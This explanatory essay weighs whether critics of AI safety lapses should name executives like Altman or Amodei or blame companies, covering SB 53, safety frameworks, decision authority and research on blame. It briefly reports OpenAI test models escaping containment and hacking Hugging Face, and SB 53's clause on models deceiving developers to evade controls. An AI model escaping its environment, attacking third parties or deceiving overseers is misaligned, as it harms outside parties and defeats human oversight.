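# Naming Executives or Companies in Public Campaigns over AI Safety Lapses

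## Safety promises, public criticism and who it names

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 the largest of them have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. Critics have accused some of these companies of breaking these promises. A critic who does so has to decide whether to blame the company or one of its leaders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Elon Musk of xAI.

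A safety lapse is an AI company's failure to do what its own safety promise, its published framework or the law required, or a serious harm it could have prevented. Personal naming is public criticism that holds an identified individual responsible for a lapse, while company-level criticism blames only the organisation. The open question is whether personal naming changes conduct when company-level criticism has not.

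### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which were public safety promises that no law required. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI is not on the list. The signatories promised to attack their own models to find flaws, share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments, which concerned public trust, were to develop ways to identify AI-made content, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, research social harms, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

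Companies faced no penalty for falling short, and the White House set up no way to check whether they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

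A company scored zero on an indicator when the researchers found no public document good enough to show that it had kept the promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such proof. Critics should therefore treat a low score as weak evidence of a lapse, though it is rather good evidence that outsiders had no way to tell whether there was one.

The British and South Korean governments obtained a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed, this time including xAI, and each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI dangers it tests for, what it does when it finds them, and who decides. According to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI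 policy documents, the signatories would also set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The promise sounds strong, but the signatories reserved the right to change their approach later if they explained the change publicly, and the text included no penalty for a breach.

The latest commitments have the same weakness, since the White House announced no means of enforcing them, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump and a group of technology executives signed the accord, which covers internal controls, outside audits and board-level review, on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding".

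Organisations signed the promises of 2023 and 2024, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists people as signatories of the new accord: Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman rather than Altman. A critic can now say that a particular person made the promise, which bears on whom to blame.

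### What California made enforceable

California has turned part of this into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect.

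California's SB 53 holds a company to its current safety promises but lets it drop earlier ones. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even for the smallest company under the full rules, the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer pays the fine, and the law sets no separate penalty for the executive who made the decision. The law does account for possible misconduct by officers and directors. Companies must pass anonymous staff warnings to them every quarter, but not to any officer or director the warning accuses.

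Altman described GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous". The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute suggests that companies have an incentive to write their own safety rules vaguely, because they can later use the ambiguity to defend themselves.

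A larger gap appeared in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, none of this triggered SB 53, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials also held that the hack fell below the reporting threshold.

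A critical safety incident must involve a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The one exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

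A lapse that SB 53 doesn't cover can still lead to a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack and similar incidents, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Most of the promises companies have made since 2023 still fall outside all of these laws, and public criticism is often the only sanction available when a company breaks one.

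### Who leads the companies, and who could remove them

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and so works under Pichai. Musk founded xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive of Meta.

Altman is the only one of these executives whom anyone has tried to remove. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed him in November 2023 over concerns about his leadership and his candour with the board, particularly on safety. Staff revolted en masse, Altman briefly went to Microsoft, and within about a week he had his job back. Nolan (2025) reported in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that, as of June 2025, the nonprofit still controlled the company and planned to keep that control through a restructuring. The board had the formal power to dismiss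 Altman, but the revolt showed that this power was worth little without the staff's consent.

The other executives differ in how easily they can be removed. Google could replace Hassabis as it could any division head. Anthropic's board can dismiss Amodei, and the company designed a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of that board. Zuckerberg and Musk are nearly impossible to remove because each has long held most of the votes in his company through a special class of shares, so a campaign to remove Zuckerberg in effect needs his consent.

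A chief executive who is hard to remove also may not have made the decision. Decision authority is the formal or actual power to approve, delay or stop an action such as releasing a model, and a framework may assign it to someone else.

### Four targets of blame

Critics target a person, an office, a company or the whole industry, and often more than one of these in the same document.

Tech Justice Law, a campaign group that also litigates, criticized Altman personally. Its complaint on behalf of a ChatGPT user, Tech Justice Law (2025), states that "Altman directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT". That sentence would be false if it named a successor instead, which is a fair test of whether a criticism is personal.

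Blame aimed at an office falls on whoever holds it. Clear examples are scarce, perhaps because everyone knows who the chief executive is. Even the Tech Justice Law sentence opens with Altman's titles. The OpenAI Files, a dossier by two watchdog groups, comes closest when it demands better "governance structures and leadership integrity" at the company. Altman's departure would not satisfy that demand unless his successor worked under different rules.

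*The MisAnthropic Statement* is an open letter aimed at a company, and its central claim is that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

The next sentence of the OpenAI Files, as Nolan quotes it, moves from OpenAI to the wider industry, "the companies leading the race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society, made the underlying argument after the White House accord. According to Rugaber and colleagues, he blamed "race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making by frontier AI developers".

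Public authorities face the same choice. Florida and California both sued OpenAI in 2026. The complaint by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs seeks to hold Altman "personally liable for the harm he has caused Floridians". Bonta, announcing California's case, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI". A company spokesperson responded by pointing to the wider industry, saying that Bonta's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

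The same critic may also choose different targets. The Midas Project helped compile the OpenAI Files, which dwell on Altman, and then brought its SB 53 complaint against OpenAI as a company. The two cases are useful for comparing naming an executive with naming a company, because they involve the same group and the same company. But the accusations also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the target.

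### When naming counts as having worked

The case for naming executives is that only a few people can approve or stop a release, so criticism of "the company" may not reach anyone who feels personally obliged to act. These people also care about their reputations with staff, investors and governments, and they can't delegate that concern to a press office.

The case against naming executives is that competition would push any leader to make similar decisions, since a company that holds back a model loses ground to rivals that do not. On that view, shaming or even removing a chief executive would not change the company's decisions.

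The spread in the scores that Wang and colleagues gave is weak evidence against the purest form of the second argument, because companies under broadly similar pressure did not all behave alike, at least in what they disclosed. But the sixteen companies are in quite different businesses, and the scores don't separate a leader's influence from that of a company's size or history.

Naming a leader worked only if conduct changed and criticism of the company alone would not have changed it. Much of what campaigners like to count does not meet the first condition. Apologies, explanations, promises and statements of agreement are verbal responses. A conduct change is something the leader or company does differently that an outsider can check, such as delaying a release or no longer enforcing a contract. Press coverage and a drop in a leader's popularity are neither verbal responses nor conduct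 changes.

The second condition is harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the naming. The practical substitute is to look for causes other than the campaign that could have produced the same change, such as a regulator, a lawsuit, staff pressure or a commercial motive. Often only people inside the company have this evidence, and some may have signed non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid people, often departing employees, to criticise the company.

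OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether naming an executive changed what a company did. On the 28th the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day Altman said on television that OpenAI was "pacing our progress". The halt was a change in conduct and not just a verbal response like Altman's remark, since anyone could see that the model had not come out. A critic who had spent that month attacking Altman by name could point to the dates and claim success. But other pressures might have been enough to prompt the halt without any criticism of Altman: the Hugging Face hack was two months old, Bonta's office had just announced its investigation, and other AI companies' leaders were due at the White House the next day. To credit the naming, the critic would need some sign that OpenAI had resisted the same demand when it was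 addressed to the company alone, and that it gave way for a reason connected with Altman personally.

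## Finding out who made the decision

Before blaming a person for a safety lapse, a critic has to find out what that person did. The company's safety framework is the natural place to start, since it should specify who recommends a release, who approves it and who can overrule the approval. Some frameworks are much more helpful than others.

### Decision authority on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is fairly clear about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the test results for each release the framework covers and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning "the CEO or a person designated by them", then makes "all final decisions", including whether to release the model and which remaining risks to accept. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without hearing from the group.

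The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In a statement on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Altman has left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The framework does not identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

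Because the framework includes the words "or a person designated by them", an outside critic can't tell from it whether Altman approved a given release himself or handed the decision to someone else.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules. It makes a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53. It does not itself identify who approves releases, and refers readers to the older framework for those details. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" when it published the new one in May.

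In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders in the area all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company had not named the executive responsible before this denial. Jain's position shows who supervises the work but not who approves a release.

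These rules may soon change. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify the company's Astra model. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for documenting the safety of training runs. A critic should keep a copy of the version in force on the day of the decision, because a later version may give the authority to someone else.

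Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies which two people make the final decision. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, in-house experts draft a Risk Report, which assesses how dangerous the company's models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. The CEO and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", the staff member who runs the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body designed to choose most of the board, learn of the decision afterwards.

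There is one exception, which *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from rivals' models, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The policy's section on procedures does not settle who judges whether the case relies on that argument. The answer determines whether two people share the responsibility or the board and the trust do. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust somewhat more power by letting it request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

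The policy refers to a Responsible Scaling Officer but doesn't name the person who holds the post. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish after the policy's first year. This evidence is too weak and too old to support blaming Kaplan for a decision made in 2026.

Google tells critics much less about who makes its decisions. The governance section of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a single paragraph that says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but identifies no person, role or committee. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI complains that this doesn't tell readers who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

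Google (2026) wrote in its report on responsible AI that Google DeepMind's "Launch Review forum" approves model releases. A separate "AGI Futures Council" of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements the forum. A critic can therefore name the forum but not its members.

The other large developers were also vague in the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Amazon's evaluators reported dangerous results to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Its senior leadership approved the safeguards. Meta left approval to an unnamed leadership team, and xAI said it intended to appoint "risk owners" but didn't say who they would be. All four frameworks were published before SB 53 took effect, so a critic should look for a newer version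 before relying on any of them.

Release rules are also little use when the lapse happens before a release. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, the company was not monitoring it. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. His explanation covers what the company believed, but not who chose to run the test without monitoring, so it isn't evidence that he was responsible.

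### Evidence that ties a person to a decision

A framework shows who was supposed to decide. To show who did, a critic needs evidence about the particular decision.

A signature or a written order is the best evidence, and the best-known example is Altman's signature on the documents that set up OpenAI's exit terms. It proves that the person approved the decision. If the file also contained the risk assessment, it proves that the person had access to the warning, but not that they read it or that the decision was their idea. Anthropic's procedure should produce such a record for every Risk Report, since the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to approve each one, though the public may never see it.

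First-hand testimony comes next. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had used its authority to delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, treats this as "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its oversight job. That seems about right. As the committee's chair, Kolter had an interest in showing that it works, but he also had good reason not to lie in court.

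The testimony also helps critics by making it harder for the committee to claim that it had no real say over a later release. It doesn't show what Kolter knew about any release the committee let through.

Critics may find more witnesses than they expect. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Some of these people could say what a leader knew when the company released a model. Anonymous testimony is weaker evidence, because readers can't judge the witness's motives or whether they were present when the decision was made.

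Formal authority proves that someone could have stopped a release, but not that they knew of a reason to. Still, a published rule is often easier to verify than secondhand accounts from unnamed insiders, because anyone can check it.

Seniority alone is weak evidence that someone made a particular decision, though it can support criticism of what senior people do control, such as budgets, appointments and the general attitude to risk. People also change jobs. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would advise on models and research. Anyone who wants to blame him for a release would need to check whether he was still running the laboratory at the time.

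The wording of a criticism should match the evidence. Formal authority over a release supports the claim that a leader "could have stopped" it, and a signature supports the claim that the leader "approved" it. A critic who writes that the leader "knew" the safeguards were missing needs a document or witness to show it.

### The problem of many hands

Even with good evidence, it may be unclear how to divide the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew nothing, and blaming the whole organisation holds no individual responsible. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, and whether they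 acted knowingly and freely.

Thompson was writing about governments, but the problem is much the same in AI companies. It helps to distinguish between causing a safety lapse, permitting it and failing to prevent it. People cause a lapse when something they do helps bring it about. They permit it when they know it is coming and have the power to stop it, but let it happen. They fail to prevent it when they have the power and the duty to stop it but do nothing, perhaps because they never checked for problems.

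In a hypothetical case, a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Tests show that a new model could, and the head of testing writes a report recommending a six-week delay to build the safeguards. The head of product, who wants to launch before a rival, sends the chief executive a one-page summary that omits the test result and the recommendation. The chief executive approves the release. The chair of the board's safety committee, who had the power to delay the release, received the full report two days earlier but never opened it.

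The chief executive caused the lapse, since the model would not have been released without their signature. A critic could fairly write that the chief executive approved a release without the required safeguards. Adding "knowingly" would be false, although approving a dangerous model on the basis of one page is a separate fault.

The head of product also caused the lapse, and is probably the most to blame, because they knew about the danger and hid it. The committee chair, who hadn't read the report, failed to prevent the lapse. If the chair had read it and done nothing, the more serious charge of permitting the lapse would apply.

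The head of testing neither caused nor permitted the release, because they objected to it and had no power to stop it. They could have gone to the board, or to the state under SB 53's whistleblower protections. Whether they should have is harder to say, but few people would consider them one of the people most to blame.

An outsider would see almost none of this. The public record would contain the release and a framework that gives the chief executive the final say. The chief executive would be the obvious person to name, which would be correct but incomplete, because the head of product would go unnoticed.

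If the chief executive had also received and read the full report, the misleading summary would hardly matter, and "knowingly" would be true. A single leaked email could establish that the chief executive had read it, but the company's organisation chart could not.

### Would another leader have done the same?

Even if the critic has the signature and the email, the leader's defenders can still raise the replacement objection, the argument that competition would have pushed anyone in the job to sign.

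"Somebody else would have done it anyway" is a poor defence against blame. Thompson did not think it cleared an official who used it. If it did, anyone who might have held the job could say the same, and nobody would be responsible for the decision.

The objection is more serious as a prediction about what a campaign can achieve. It counts most against demands for a leader to resign, since the successor would face the same rivals. It counts less against pressure on a leader who stays, because personal criticism gives that leader a reason not to sign, and a successor who expected the same treatment would have that reason too. The objection's strength also depends on the decision, since competition gives any leader a reason to release early but much less reason to impose harsh contracts on departing staff.

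The ideal test would replace the leader and keep everything else the same. Nobody can run that test, but Anthropic's history comes closer than most. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded the company in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several former employees, the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. If OpenAI's leaders were the problem, a company run by people who distrusted them should have behaved differently.

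Many critics think it ultimately did not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting other people's opinions, so his remark is stronger evidence of lost trust than of bad conduct. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns. The MisAnthropic Statement makes a similar case against the company.

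Anthropic's policy is better evidence for the objection. In earlier versions, the company committed to reducing the risks of its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and now explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the replacement objection applied to a company instead of a person. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

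The other two companies make similar allowances for competition. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival. Google, when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, may consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, made its change ten months after OpenAI's version came out. The three companies have quite different leaders, so I doubt that personalities explain why all of them made allowances for what their rivals do.

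 Competition is the likelier explanation.

Anthropic is still an imperfect test because its founders chose to compete at the frontier. Its record can only show how safety-minded leaders behave once they have joined the race. A leader who would rather not race is unlikely to be running such a company. This makes a campaign to replace one chief executive with another less promising, because most of the candidates will have made the same choice.

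Anthropic replies that taking part has made the industry safer. A spokesperson told Nolan that it has sought "a race to the top on safety", in which it makes rivals compete on safety by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. The dates offer some support for this. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and most of OpenAI's framework dates from that December. Google followed in May 2024 with a framework whose current version cites both companies' policies among the work that informed it.

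But rivals may have had other reasons to follow. OpenAI credits METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with first proposing such policies, and governments were asking for safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The reply also doesn't address the protesters' main complaint that Anthropic is helping to speed up the race.

Anthropic's record mostly supports the replacement objection when it comes to the pace of development, but it also supports the critics who think leaders matter to how a company makes its decisions. Anthropic and Google faced much the same competition, yet Anthropic's policy specifies which two officers must approve a Risk Report, while Google's published framework doesn't identify anyone.

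## Choosing to name a person or a company

A critic who can prove that a leader approved a release still has to decide whether to name that leader publicly. The choice depends on how the public reacts to blame and how companies react to pressure. Researchers have studied both outside AI, but they know much more about how the public reacts than about how companies do.

### How people judge a broken promise

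Many alleged safety lapses at AI companies are broken promises, and people seem to take a promise more seriously when an individual makes it. *A Person–Organization Discontinuity in Contract Perception* (Haran, 2013) compared how people see the contracts of individuals and of organisations. People were more likely to think of an individual's contract as a promise, so they saw breaking it as a moral wrong. They saw an organisation's breach as closer to a legitimate business decision. Wording the obligation as a promise removed the difference.

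An AI company that drops a safety commitment may therefore be able to pass this off as a change of strategy. People seem to accept reasons such as Anthropic's appeal to its rivals' behaviour when they come from an organisation. A critic could restore the sense of a broken promise by naming whoever made it, which is easier now that Amodei, Musk and other leaders have signed the White House accord. But quoting the company's promise word for word might work just as well, without naming anyone. Haran studied formal contracts, in which each side owes the other something, so applying the result to public pledges is a guess.

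Other experiments suggest the opposite. Researchers described identical misdeeds, such as negligently polluting a stream, but attributed them to individuals for some participants and to businesses for others. In a sample of 735 adults from six countries, participants rated the businesses slightly more unethical than the individuals, at 3.92 out of 5 against 3.72. They seemed to assume that a business does more harm and has more control over its actions. When the researchers made the harm and the blame explicit, the difference was no longer significant.

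Treating contracts as a special case doesn't easily reconcile the two results, because one experiment in the second series included a failure to pay a plumber for contract work, and the pattern did not clearly differ from one misdeed to another. At the least, people don't seem to judge companies more leniently than individuals as a general rule. After an obvious harm such as the Hugging Face hack, critics probably don't need an executive's name to make people angry. A name may help more when the lapse is a quiet change to a policy document.

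*Formal and Social Enforcement in Response to Individual Versus Corporate Transgressions* (Haran, Teichman and Feldman, 2016) found across three studies that people judged individuals more severely for intentional harm and corporations more severely for negligence. This evidence favors naming OpenAI over the hack, which looks more like negligence than a leader's deliberate choice. The case for naming Altman is stronger with OpenAI's exit terms, because he signed them, which is a deliberate act.

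Participants were also reluctant to let public shaming replace state action, and were generally more reluctant when the target was an individual. A campaign against a named leader might therefore win more support by asking for an official investigation than by asking the public to punish that person.

### Anger, sympathy and apologies

Names also affect how angry people get. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) found that people punish an identified wrongdoer more than an equivalent unidentified one, even when the identification conveys nothing meaningful about the person. Participants' self-reported anger accounted for the effect.

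Small and Loewenstein compared identified wrongdoers with unidentified ones, but a critic of OpenAI is usually choosing between two targets that everyone can already identify. Their result applies more directly to the choice between writing "a senior OpenAI executive approved this" and naming the executive. It also raises a problem of fairness, because the extra punishment that identified wrongdoers received in the experiment had nothing to do with what they had done. Later research on identified offenders has been mixed, and some studies have found that identification helps the offender. One suggestion is that the effect depends on whether the person punishing was also the victim.

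People can get angry at a company even when no individual is named. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) found in four experiments that people think companies can have intentions but can't feel pain. As a result, people felt anger at companies that did wrong but no sympathy for companies that were wronged.

Blaming the company therefore has an advantage for a critic, because the public has less sympathy for a company than for a named executive. An executive can come to be seen as a victim, especially if the accusation turns out to be exaggerated. The sympathy gap was smaller among participants who had been senior executives, and when the researchers presented Google as more like a person. Directors and investors may therefore feel sorry for an AI company when the general public does not. A company whose main product holds conversations might also get more sympathy if that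 makes it seem more like a person, although the experiments did not test this.

Anger helps a campaign only while it lasts, and naming a chief executive may make it fade sooner. Tang and Gray (2018), in *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness*, tested what happens when people picture a company through its leader. They told 200 online participants about a fictional technology firm that had used child labour. Half saw a picture of its headquarters and half saw a picture of its chief executive. All then read that angry people had insulted the firm on social media and sent it threats, including the same picture crossed out.

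Participants who had seen the chief executive were more satisfied with this punishment, rating it 3.27 out of 7 against 2.79 for the headquarters. They also thought the threats had caused more suffering, which seemed to explain part of the difference. Tang and Gray found the same pattern in a preregistered repeat with 668 people, and again when the threats in the headquarters condition went to every manager and employee, so that more people were threatened than in the chief executive condition.

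Participants were more satisfied even though the firm had not changed anything. A campaign that wants a company to change its conduct needs supporters who stay dissatisfied until it does, so this difference counts against naming the chief executive. The ratings were low in both groups, however, so the experiment doesn't suggest that people would lose interest after a few insults.

The same problem is more serious with apologies. Tang and Gray told another 322 people about a fictional restaurant that had given more than 30 customers food poisoning, then showed them an apology from its chief executive, a server or the restaurant's own account. People rated the chief executive's apology as more sincere than the restaurant's, at 4.80 against 4.24 out of 7. They were also more willing to forgive the restaurant, and trusted it more, after the chief executive's apology. A larger experiment with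 601 people and a more formal apology gave similar results.

If AI companies are like other companies in this respect, an apology from Altman or Amodei would do more to calm the public than one from a press office. A campaign that names the leader invites such an apology, which is only words and takes little effort. The critic should therefore state in the original accusation what conduct would count as a remedy.

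Blaming an individual may also weaken support for punishing the company. In the last of the experiments on identical misdeeds, 176 community college students read about lapses, such as badly stored customer data, that were attributed either to a business or to one of its employees. They could then sign what they believed was a real petition to fine the business. They supported a fine in 77.5% of cases when the business was blamed and in 65.9% when the employee was.

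The experiment's finding matters to anyone who wants California to fine a company under SB 53. But the people blamed in the experiment were ordinary employees, and a chief executive represents the company in a way that a clerk who loses time cards does not. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether blaming Altman would make people more willing to fine OpenAI or lead them to treat the problem as a flaw in his character.

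### Whether the pressure changes conduct

All of these experiments measured what people thought of a wrongdoer or how they wanted to punish one. There is much less research on whether the wrongdoer then behaves better.

The most relevant evidence on individuals is about pay. *The power of the pen and executive compensation* (Core, Guay and Larcker, 2008) examined more than 11,000 press articles about chief executives' pay from 1994 to 2002. Journalists chose their targets fairly well, since negative coverage tracked excess pay (the part not explained by factors such as company size and industry) more closely than it tracked total pay. They were also drawn to executives who had cashed in large stock options, which suggests some sensationalism.

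The criticism seems to have had very little effect. Core and colleagues found little evidence that companies responded by cutting excess pay or replacing their chief executives more often. Larcker told the Stanford Graduate School of Business, in *Excessive Executive Pay Makes Headlines, But So What?*, that such stories were "largely 'fun' reading with no impact", although one would expect them to stir up shareholders.

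Once the researchers accounted for an executive's earlier pay, the amount of bad publicity did not predict later pay. Executives criticized for excessive pay were more likely to see it fall back towards normal, but unusually high pay tends to fall back anyway, so a careless analysis could have credited the criticism for the drop. Campaigners against AI executives could make the same mistake. They tend to attack a leader when a company's conduct is at its worst, so some improvement may follow whatever they do.

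The pay study is still a harsh test of personal naming, because few people will give up money over newspaper criticism, and a press story may not include a demand the board could accept. An executive would give up much less by agreeing to publish a test report or release former staff from a contract. The study is more relevant to campaigns to have a leader dismissed, because it looked at dismissals directly and found little effect.

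The best evidence on organisations is more encouraging. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that inspects workplaces, began sending local media and trade publications press releases about employers that broke its rules. The policy required a release whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to *Regulation by Shaming* in the trade magazine Safety+Health.

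The cutoff made a good natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, except that OSHA publicises only the first. If nearby employers behave better after the larger fine, the publicity is the likely reason. Johnson (2020) used this comparison in *Regulation by Shaming* and found that publicising one facility's violations led other facilities to comply much better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

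In an earlier draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) separated the effect of shaming on the publicized firm from its effect on other firms that want to avoid the same treatment. The figure of 210 inspections measures the second effect. Criticism of OpenAI could therefore work by changing what Google does, and a campaigner who watched only OpenAI would miss that change. But OSHA's publicity could reach many similar workplaces, while there are few frontier AI companies and they already follow each other's troubles closely.

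Johnson's evidence also suggests that employers cared because they wanted to avoid costly responses from their workers. The violations put workers at risk, and workers could complain, organise or leave. Researchers at AI companies have similar power. OpenAI's staff used it against the board in November 2023, although they did so in support of the chief executive. Criticism of a company may therefore work best when its staff believe it.

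These two studies do not establish that naming companies works and naming people doesn't. OSHA's press releases might have had an even larger effect if they had named plant managers. OSHA is also a government agency, and its releases announced official findings about rules that already bound every reader. A watchdog's complaint about an AI company usually has no such authority, and the company can dispute what its own framework means.

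No published study appears to have directly compared how naming an executive and naming a company affect conduct. A good study would make the same accusation and demand at many similar companies, name the chief executive at a randomly chosen half, and later check which companies complied. There are too few frontier AI companies for that, so critics have to compare a handful of cases.

Criticism of a company can also hurt the wrong people. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, some people took their anger out on BP petrol stations. BP had sold the stations years before, so independent owners suffered. An accurate accusation against the executive responsible would at least have spared them.

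### Why campaigners name people anyway

Campaigners named individuals long before anyone ran these experiments. The best-known advice comes from Saul Alinsky, a community organiser in Chicago, whose thirteenth rule in *Rules for Radicals* (1971) is "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it."

Alinsky's main reason is that people in large organisations shift responsibility to one another. The president of a corporation says a decision is up to the board, and the board says it is up to the shareholders. If a campaign changes target each time, it never has anyone to put pressure on. "Freezing" the target means choosing one person and refusing to move on, even when that person objects that others are also to blame. Alinsky expected some of those others to reveal themselves anyway by coming to the target's defence.

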